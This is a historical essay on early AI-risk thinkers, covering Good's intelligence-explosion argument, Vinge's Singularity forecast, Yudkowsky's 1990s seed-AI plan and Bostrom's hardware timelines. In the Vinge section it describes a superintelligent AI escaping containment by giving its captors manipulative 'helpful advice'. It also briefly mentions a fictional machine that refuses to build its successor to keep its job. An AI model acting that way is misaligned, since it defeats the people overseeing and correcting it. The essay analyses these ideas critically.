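# How early AI-risk advocates argued that unaligned AI was urgent, and how soon and how fast they expected it

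## The people, the terms and the three questions in dispute

Between about 1993 and 2016, a small group of writers, philosophers and donors argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was among the most urgent dangers facing humanity. They worried about unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. They held that such a machine could pose an existential risk once it outgrew human control, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. They agreed on little else. Only some named a year for its arrival. Some expected a machine to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within hours, while others thought this would take decades.

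The period begins with Vernor Vinge (1993), a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The period ends in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large Californian grant-maker, made AI safety one of its focus areas. Both dates are a little arbitrary, since the central argument is a generation older than Vinge's paper and comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking.

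Three younger people did most of the arguing after 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit through which he at first meant to build a benevolent superhuman AI. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and gave the field its usual definition of superintelligence, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Robin Hanson, an American economist, ran the blog where Yudkowsky did much of his early writing. The two disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their exchange as a book. Much of the early money came from the investor Peter Thiel and from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped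 build Skype.

The dates below follow *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. Burden and colleagues date the Singularity Institute's change of name to 2012, a year earlier than in the chronology.

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2005 | Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford |
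| 2006 | Hanson starts the blog *Overcoming Bias* |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk launches at Cambridge |
| 2014 | The Future of Life Institute and the forecasting project AI Impacts start work |
| 2015 | OpenAI starts, with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman |
| 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI launches at Berkeley; Open Philanthropy takes up AI safety |

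### Good's argument

The idea that machines might overtake their makers predates Good, who added a specific mechanism. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

He first published the idea in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), which was mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Near the end, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. This guess assumed that someone would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners could have it design a better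 one, and an "explosion" would follow. He expected only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some critical size. He concluded that work on ordinary computers mattered because it would lengthen the interval and give people time to adapt. He thought the result could be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

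The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
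4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never have to invent anything again, on one condition: it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first two steps in this passage are close to true by definition, and the third follows if "better" means better than what human engineers could make. The fourth also requires each generation of machines to build a more intelligent one, as Chalmers explains in *The Singularity*, a later philosophical paper on Good's argument. An essay on Gizmodo is therefore too generous in calling the passage a "simple and elegant proof". A machine that out-designs every engineer might start such a sequence, but each improvement might also be harder than the last, so that the sequence slows down or stops. Good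 did not estimate how large the improvements would be or how long each would take, so his argument supports an explosion of unknown speed.

Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that a machine of merely average human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably reach ultraintelligence for about double the cost. This is a guess, but it is his main reason for thinking that human-level machines would not stay at human level. The other objection came from a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

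The proviso about docility deserves more attention than Good gave it. It relies on the machine to explain how to control it. But a machine that gives honest and complete advice on how to restrain it is already under control in the respect that matters, so the proviso assumes much of what it is supposed to provide. The 1965 paper does not explain how to make a machine docile, and later writers on AI risk spent most of their effort on that problem.

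Good was mostly urging people to build an ultra-intelligent machine, not warning them about it. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much. He conceded, though, that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant. When Vinge quoted the argument in 1993, he kept the clause about docility but left out the opening sentence. Readers who know Good only from such quotations will think him more pessimistic than he was.

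Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His evidence was thin. He expected computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and he expected the achievements of people and machines working closely together to attract large grants by then. He thought the machine would probably be a vast artificial neural net that learned by reward and punishment, as a child does, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking its neurons. He described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions.

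### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge adopted Good's mechanism but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann had meant accelerating ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essential part.

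The abstract of Vinge's paper makes the famous claim that within thirty years we would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The body of the paper is more careful. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This improved on the usual practice because a forecast with an earliest and a latest date can turn out wrong.

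Vinge listed four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge's dates are for superhuman intelligence by any route, so people who cite them as a forecast of AI alone are attributing to him a claim he did not make. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence was a much easier route than pure AI. He had hoped it would also be safer, but ended up unsure.

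The first three routes depend on hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. That gives 2002 to 2032, nearly the same window as Vinge's. But Vinge also wrote that the software would probably be tricky, and that self-aware machines would therefore not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. By that reasoning, the AI route should lag behind Moravec's dates, not match them. Vinge also reported that a minority at the workshop suspected single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, so the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power. If they were right, he said, the Singularity might never come, and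 hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

He was less guarded about speed. He expected a runaway faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He supported this with an analogy. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while people solve many of the same problems thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen. Machines that ran such simulations faster still, he argued, would open a comparable gap. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody could derive a figure in days or months from it.

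Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible at all, no one could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which bans the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He was equally doubtful about containment, which the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape. He also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work, because rules strict enough to be effective would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He thought people still had some freedom to set the starting conditions, but admitted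 that he did not know which ones to choose.

He named physical extinction as one possible result, and put no probability on it. He could also picture immortality and a golden age.

### When, how fast and how bad

Anyone who calls unaligned AI urgent is taking a position on three questions. The first is when AI of a stated ability will first exist. People in the field call an estimate of that date a timeline, and a timeline for human-level AI (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) may be much shorter than one for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The second is the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast or hard takeoff lasts hours to months, too short for society to react while it happens. A slow or soft takeoff takes years or decades and has visible economic effects along the way. The third is the default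 outcome, meaning what happens if nobody makes a special effort to align the AI.

The advocates came to divide the case in much this way. In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and his colleague Anna Salamon defended three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that an intelligence explosion would probably follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. The first claim allows almost ninety years for human-level AI to arrive. By 2012 the institute was describing its purpose in terms of the second and third claims. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says that the institute aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, without saying when one might occur.

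The answers to the three questions affect one another, but none of them settles the other two. A fast takeoff, for example, makes a bad outcome more likely because it leaves no time to notice and correct a mistake. Suppose two people in 2005 hold different views. The first expects human-level AI in 2080 and a takeoff lasting a few weeks. She thinks making the machine safe will take sixty or seventy years of research, all of which must be finished beforehand. By her estimate the work must begin between 2010 and 2020, and hardly anyone is preparing for it, so she calls it urgent. The second expects human-level AI in 2020, sixty years earlier than she does, but he isn't worried because he thinks takeoff will last thirty years and companies will fix faults as they appear, much as they do with cars.

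Some people did hold something like the second view. Moravec argued in 1998 that machines could reach human levels of intelligence by 2040. He welcomed the prospect, and *Timeline of AI safety* quotes him as saying that they would "share our goals and values" and be the children of our minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best known of these optimists, published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Burden and colleagues report that he confidently dated the Singularity to 2045, within the lifetime of many of his readers. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress, followed by a world without poverty, disease or want.

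Kurzweil's date is fifteen years later than Vinge's outer limit, but both are near enough that anyone who feared the event would have had reason to act. Kurzweil did not fear it much, because he thought people would be able to control human-level AI. Moravec made a similar assumption in his remark about shared goals, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to reject that assumption.

A sceptic could see little difference between Vinge and Kurzweil. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed both at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues think this scepticism was reasonable at the time, because the claims were speculation without a formal framework or observations to support them. That is a good reason to doubt the predicted dates and an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't favour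 Kurzweil's confidence about the outcome over Vinge's fear of it.

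## Yudkowsky's plan to build AI before nanotechnology, 1996–2001

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky was about as confident of a good outcome from advanced AI as Kurzweil, and in more of a hurry to reach it. He thought nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, could drive humanity extinct, and he proposed building a superhuman AI to prevent that. So the first people to organise around the timing of advanced AI wanted it to arrive sooner.

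### The arithmetic of "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky wrote *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, at seventeen, and revised it for years. The May 2001 edition, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, keeps the central question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AIs are doing the research?

His answer is a short calculation, which the blogger Laurel Papworth copied out in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005). It assumes that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AIs as capable as those engineers take over the job. The AIs also need two years of work for each doubling, but these are subjective years, meaning years as the AIs experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. After that the AIs run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one calendar year and the one after that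 in six months.

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Total time elapsed | Speed at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 3.875 years | 32 times |
| 10th | about 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 1,024 times |

The doubling times, in years, form the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which sums to four, so any number of doublings would fit within four years of the day that machines match people. The argument doesn't depend on infinitely many doublings, which no real computer could achieve. Ten would already produce researchers who do a thousand years of thinking in one year.

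Yudkowsky also gave a year for this. From then-current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, he calculated that "the numbers match" in 2021. That is the year the hardware would equal a brain, and the series would then run out in 2025. He added that he would like to do it sooner.

The date assumes that the software will be ready when the hardware is, which Vinge had already questioned. The four-year figure also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the last, the calendar times are 2, 1.5, 1.125 … years, which sum to eight. If each takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes two calendar years, so computers keep improving at their old rate and there is no singularity. Some steps also take calendar time however fast the engineers think. If building the factory for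 each new chip took three months, the interval between doublings could never fall below three months. Computers would still get up to sixteen times faster every year, but they would not reach a singularity within four years.

Yudkowsky later gave a reason to doubt that faster computers speed up human research much. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he guessed that giving Intel's engineers much older or much newer machines would lengthen or shorten an eighteen-month doubling time by about a month, because computing power was not what limited them. This is consistent with the essay, in which the engineers themselves run on the chips, but it means that the acceleration begins only when AIs replace human engineers. The date of that change can't be calculated from the essay's arithmetic.

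Papworth replied with a joke that the number of Elvis impersonators had grown from 170 in 1957 to at least 85,000, so by 2019 they would make up a third of the world's population. The joke is a reasonable objection to the date of 2021, which Yudkowsky got by extending a trend, but a weaker one to the four years, for which he at least offered a mechanism.

### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky (1999) turned the wish to do it sooner into a programme in *The Plan to Singularity*, a book-length web document that he kept revising through 2000. He defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as anything that sterilised the Earth and so permanently ruled out such a mind. A war that killed billions would count as a partial failure.

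Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause of failure. He considered deliberate war with nanotechnological weapons far more likely and far more deadly than the "grey goo" some people feared, meaning tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. He expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses as fast as possible, keep them from everyone else, and immediately exploit them for blackmail or attack, while others tried to break in and steal them. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that helped prevent a nuclear war, and that nanoweapons lack those limitations. He predicted that the world would be destroyed if nobody intervened.

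Yudkowsky admitted that he could not say what would happen in the middle of this scenario. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take. He said he found it hard to imagine even his own reaction. He was also unsure how the scenario would end. He thought that most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties, and saw "a significant probability" that humanity would die out. His whole timetable depended on that probability, but he gave no figure for it.

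To set the timetable, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others arrived first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015. He gave a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He conceded that he had not explained where most of these numbers came from.

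On these figures, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI and could destroy the world in the meantime. Yudkowsky dismissed uploading as a way out because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and hard to speed up. AI was only ten years behind, and he thought money and effort could speed it up, so he aimed to finish it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. By his revised estimate, an AI finished in 2010 would have had only about an even chance of arriving before nanotechnology.

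Yudkowsky's target date for AI in the *Plan*, 2005 or 2010, was the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. He wrote that it was "not the most likely date", so quoting it as his prediction is a misreading. He allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly. "We can't count on finishing by 2005," he wrote. "We also can't count on delaying until 2020." He considered AI urgent because he couldn't rule out an early disaster. That reasoning would hold even if the dates were quite uncertain, but not if nanotechnological weapons turned out to be fifty years away.

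Some people who wanted a singularity preferred to reach it through uploading rather than AI, because they thought minds that began as human would be kinder. Yudkowsky doubted that a mind's origin made much difference. He argued that even if uploads would be kinder, fighting AI projects would make both routes less likely and nanowar more likely. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," he wrote about what kind of singularity people got, a conclusion that follows only if almost any superhuman AI would be better than none.

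### From a programming language to a superhuman mind

Yudkowsky's proposed rescue was a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than people but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to circuit design. He considered a true mind too complex for any one project to write on a realistic budget, so he wanted a whole industry to do most of the work, even if the people in it weren't trying to build a mind.

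The route went roughly as follows:

1. Release Flare, a new programming language, as open-source software that volunteers can improve.
2. Release Aicore, a general framework for AI, and sell businesses on it as a cheaper way to write and debug their software.
3. Let profit draw in thousands of programmers, who extend the framework and add knowledge to it.
4. Develop a compiler (the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for the machine) that can improve its own code.
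5. Use all of this to build Elisson, the seed AI, and run it on the institute's own machines or on a rented supercomputer.

None of it existed yet. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for promoting "aggravated vaporware". He called all his development times wild guesses. He expected Aicore to have no substantial body of users for at least four years, which he said made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic. If the AI industry got going in four years, he thought, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six", including the seed AI. He did not estimate how long each part of that work would take, and he thought it pointless to try. The total of ten years matched his deadline of 2010, so he seems to have fitted the schedule to the date he needed.

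He was more definite about takeoff. He hoped and prayed, and "guesstimated" from a curve in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), that there was very little chance of ending up with an AI that stayed at human level, though he had subtitled that essay "A Series of Educated Guesses". He relied on Good's mechanism, in which the AI redesigns itself, and saw no reason for the process to stall at the level human evolution happened to reach. His one piece of historical evidence, offered tongue in cheek, was that Cro-Magnons are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, so a small gain in intelligence near the human level should bring a sharp gain in programming ability. This is a reason to expect progress beyond human level, but it gives no rate, for the same reason that Good's argument gives none.

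In the *Plan*, the superhuman AI would then develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most, working from a small laboratory in the institute's basement. Its tiny machines would spread quietly across the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to protect against nanotechnology in human hands by having an AI get it first and police the planet with it. Everyone would then stop dying. At the time, about 150,000 people died each day.

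The safety of this approach depended on the AI's goals, but the *Plan* says little about how to get them right. Yudkowsky feared that the institute's directors would lose their nerve at the last moment, or would demand "unworkable Asimov Laws" (the fixed rules of obedience that robots follow in Isaac Asimov's stories). He listed leaving the seed AI alone among the risks that a mature person had to accept. He thought whoever understood the AI best should decide how to program it, because that person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". But the person who understands a machine best can still be wrong about what it will do. If a superhuman AI could itself cause extinction, hurrying to build one only replaces one extinction risk with another. Yudkowsky accepted such risks because he thought the alternative might well be a sterile planet.

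### Recruits, money and the law

Yudkowsky used "memetics" to mean the deliberate spreading of ideas, and he planned different messages for different audiences. Internet tycoons and programmers would get the complete message. Science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired* would get a milder one, about a hopeful future they could think of as theirs. He would mostly have preferred silence toward the wider public. In his ideal case, politicians did not interfere, television did not turn the Singularity into a fad, and the "citadels of technophobia" were busy worrying about something else. He doubted that the silence would last, since the idea was powerful and someone would spread it anyway.

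Yudkowsky planned to write in layers. A magazine article or other first document would keep the more alarming possibilities vague and lead interested readers to a website, which would link to the full technical essays. He graded audiences by "shock level", meaning how much future technology they could contemplate comfortably, and advised against jumps of more than two levels. His rules for himself were that a writer should say nothing he did not believe, and that readers who went on to the whole story should never feel they had been lied to in the first article. He thought it would be unethical to get people attached to a glorious future and then use that attachment to persuade them that there were no risks.

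These are better rules than most publicists follow. But an author who expected AIs to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule could still write a first article about superhuman minds giving aid, and let the reader picture something mild. A reader who later learned what the author expected might well feel misled, even if the article followed the rules.

Yudkowsky estimated that he would need at least a thousand actual readers to gain one helper, or perhaps a hundred if the readers were already comfortable with such ideas. At that rate, reaching a few technically minded people was worth more than reaching the public. He also did not plan around small gifts, because he had read that charities typically get 80 per cent of their funds from a few large donors. He hoped his project would become the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires, a "Silicon Crusade". He rejected venture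 capital because he thought that by the time a company had gone public and could start on the real project, "the planet will probably have fried".

His budgets went up in stages, and he admitted that even their orders of magnitude were guesses.

| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work for charitable status |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time programmers, one of them Yudkowsky |
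| Middle term | About $10 million | Development teams, a paid evangelist, writers, conventions and an office |
| Long term | About $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI, deep research, mass publicity and influence on policy |

Yudkowsky thought his institute could begin with $100,000 but would need $300,000 on hand to be sure of surviving three years. For comparison, he noted that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity, had spent $404,000 in 1997. He thought that with ten million dollars and unlimited time, his institute could go as far as it needed to with Flare and Aicore, and that the hundreds of millions would let it work faster.

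The *Plan* treats government mainly as an obstacle. Yudkowsky wanted to fight attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries and being ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. In the worst case, the programmers would go underground and send in their code anonymously and encrypted. He had dropped an earlier scheme to run the AI across the internet, largely because it gave regulators and protesters an obvious target. He also worried that a US patent on some algorithm essential to thought would outlast the deadline, since patents last twenty years, and he considered having programmers abroad write any module that American law blocked.

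Yudkowsky thought a complete ban in the United States was unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, which is one reason he was so selective about publicity. He expected the public to object and planned to finish building AI before they could.

### Joy's opposite conclusion

In April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy had much the same fears. He warned that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and intelligent robots could produce things that copy themselves, and that a small group might build them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He thought that by about 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as in 2000, which could be enough for a robot as intelligent as a person.

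He proposed relinquishment, in which people would give up developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them, with inspections to check that everyone complied. He also thought scientists should refuse to do the work.

By Yudkowsky's figures, the outcome depended on whether AI or nanotechnology arrived first. AI could arrive first if it came ten years sooner or if nanotechnology came ten years later. He put all his effort into speeding up AI and hardly considered slowing nanotechnology down. One of his rules was to assume that someone in any large group will do the thing you are worried about, and a ban fails if even one laboratory ignores it. His own arrangements for moving abroad and going underground show how someone might ignore a ban. Joy relied on inspectors to catch such people. Joy also counted intelligent machines among the dangers, so he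 did not see an early superhuman AI as a rescue.

The two men disagreed mainly about whom to trust. Joy thought that governments and scientists could hold back for decades. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons offer some precedent for this, though countries have broken them. Yudkowsky thought, without any precedent, that a machine nobody had yet designed would use absolute power well.

The best-known replies at the time were to Joy. Kurzweil objected that giving up whole fields of technology would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, though he accepted narrower limits, such as on nanotechnology that copies itself in the wild. John Seely Brown of Xerox and the researcher Paul Duguid complained that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They pointed out that public protest had already slowed genetically modified crops, and that nanotechnology was still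 at an early stage of research. Their point also applies to Yudkowsky, who took public resistance to AI seriously enough to plan an escape from the country but made no allowance for resistance that might delay nanotechnology and give him more time.

### The institute and its forecast for AI

The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000 to carry out the plan and build a seed AI. Yudkowsky soon added a note to the *Plan* calling much of it obsolete. The institute no longer intended to develop in the open, and it might not need to start an industry. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might need fewer resources than he had thought. The old plan would be the fallback if the problem proved harder than expected.

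By 2001 the institute was forecasting that its AI would become transhuman, meaning smarter than any person, between 2005 and 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. It called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky's earlier best estimate for AI without a special effort, 2020, was now the latest date in the range, and the old deadline had become the likely date. He may have had good grounds for more optimism, but the support he cited was a new version of his own design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, rather than a program that anyone could test. The forecast deserves suspicion because it moved by ten years on that evidence, to the date he needed. Yudkowsky was also beginning to doubt that a superhuman mind would be benevolent unless people worked hard to make it so. This doubt later led the institute to switch from building AI to making it safe.

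## Bostrom's papers of 1998–2003: a date from hardware and a priority from the size of the future

Yudkowsky got his date of 2021 by comparing the speed of computers with the processing power of the brain. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, made the same comparison in an academic journal and showed his calculations. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In three more papers over the next five years, he argued that reducing the risk of extinction should come before almost everything else, an argument that didn't depend on when superhuman AI would arrive.

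### Six doublings or sixteen

Bostrom gave two estimates of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He got the higher one by multiplying about 10¹¹ neurons by about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) each, about 100 signals a second per synapse and roughly 5 bits a signal, then rounding the product. The lower one came from Moravec, who worked out how much computing a robot needs to pick out edges in an image, as the retina does, and scaled that up to the whole brain. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much above the higher figure and might be far below it, because neurons often fire together in large groups and so duplicate one another's work.

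The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Speeds had been doubling every 18 months under Moore's law, the observed pattern of growth in computing power, and the latest data suggested every 12. Reaching 10¹⁴ would require a machine 67 times faster, or about six doublings, and reaching 10¹⁷ would require about sixteen. The table adds two higher estimates. One comes from Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate brain tissue in fine detail, which Bostrom discussed in a 2005 postscript. The other is a thousand times Bostrom's own higher figure of 10¹⁷.

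| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaled up from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | Start of 2004 | Start of 2007 |
| Every neuron simulated simply | 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 |
| Every neuron simulated in Blue Brain's detail | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 23.7 | 2021 | 2033 |
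| A thousand times the simple simulation | 10²⁰ | 26.0 | End of 2023 | End of 2036 |

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it moves the date by ten years at the faster rate and fifteen at the slower. The method is attractive because someone can badly misjudge the brain's computing power and still get the date right to within a couple of decades. Bostrom's own dates for the higher estimate were 2015 and 2024, slightly later than the table's. They fit 2.5 × 10¹⁷, the product of his numbers before he rounded it down.

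The choice of computer affects the predicted date about as much as the brain estimate does. Bostrom's dates are for the best supercomputer in the world, and he thought AI researchers might wait up to ten more years for a machine that fast. Ten years after 2024 is 2034, roughly the end of the century's first third. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, although all his dates for the higher estimate fall after that.

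Bostrom expected the software to come from copying the brain's basic principles. When experimenters rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets, the part of the cortex that normally handles sound became sensitive to sights. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. These findings suggest that much of the cortex starts out as a general-purpose learner. If so, engineers would not have to copy a separate inborn design for every ability. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain in fifteen years, by 2012.

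The ferret experiments are decent evidence that the brain's learning method is general, but not of how long it would take to find that method. Bostrom based his fifteen-year estimate mostly on neuroscience's progress over the previous fifteen years and on its improving instruments. His explanation for AI's earlier disappointments was stronger. Researchers in the 1970s had computers about as powerful as an insect's brain, and he thought they had achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. If so, we can't infer much from their failure about what people could do with a million times the computing power.

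In the same postscript, Bostrom recorded that by October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L was performing 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, and that speeds had doubled about every thirteen months since 1997. The hardware forecast had done well, but Bostrom added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The lack of a breakthrough counted against the hope that software would follow hardware closely, though it did not refute Bostrom, who had allowed for a delay before researchers got such machines.

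The 1998 paper outlines a case for believing that superintelligence will arrive by 2033, which is easy to mistake for a prediction. It gives no overall probability. Its conclusion calls the hardware likely, but about the software Bostrom said only that his fifteen years was "not implausible". In 2008 he explained that he had outlined the case *for* and had not denied that there was a case against. All things considered, he put the probability below 50 per cent. The words "outline the case for believing" already appear in Bostrom (1997), an early version of the paper, so he did not invent this distinction afterwards.

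### Whether hardware can fix a date

Yudkowsky later rejected the whole method, including his own early use of it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagined telling Moravec in 1988 that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building a mind, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. People can plot only the first on a graph, and ignorance of even one of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

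Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that an AI built with the knowledge of 1997 would have needed 10²⁵ operations a second, and that every decade research cuts this requirement tenfold and computers get a thousand times faster. Computers would then meet the requirement in about 2030. If it had started at 10³⁵, they would meet it in about 2055. Neither calculation uses the computing power of the brain, and no one could learn which is closer to the truth by studying the retina.

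In the dialogue, Moravec replies that he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but that Moore's law would make up the difference in only ten years. Yudkowsky answers that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. Yudkowsky is unfair to the real Moravec in one respect, because the Moravec in the dialogue predicts human-level AI for about 2010, the year when supercomputers were due to match the brain. Readers objected that Moravec's 1988 book put human equivalence forty years away, in about 2028.

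A third character in the dialogue, Humbali, offers a more modest defence. He argues that human-level AI would be unlikely if the best computers could manage only ten million operations a second, and that its absence would be surprising if they could manage ten quintillion (10¹⁹). Yudkowsky replies that a range this wide could easily contain the right answer by coincidence. The range covers about forty doublings, or forty to sixty years of progress at Bostrom's two rates.

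Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy made a similar defence, in earnest, of a far more elaborate hardware forecast that his colleague Ajeya Cotra had written in 2020. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) granted that the method puts too much weight on computing power, but thought it useful for setting bounds on the date.

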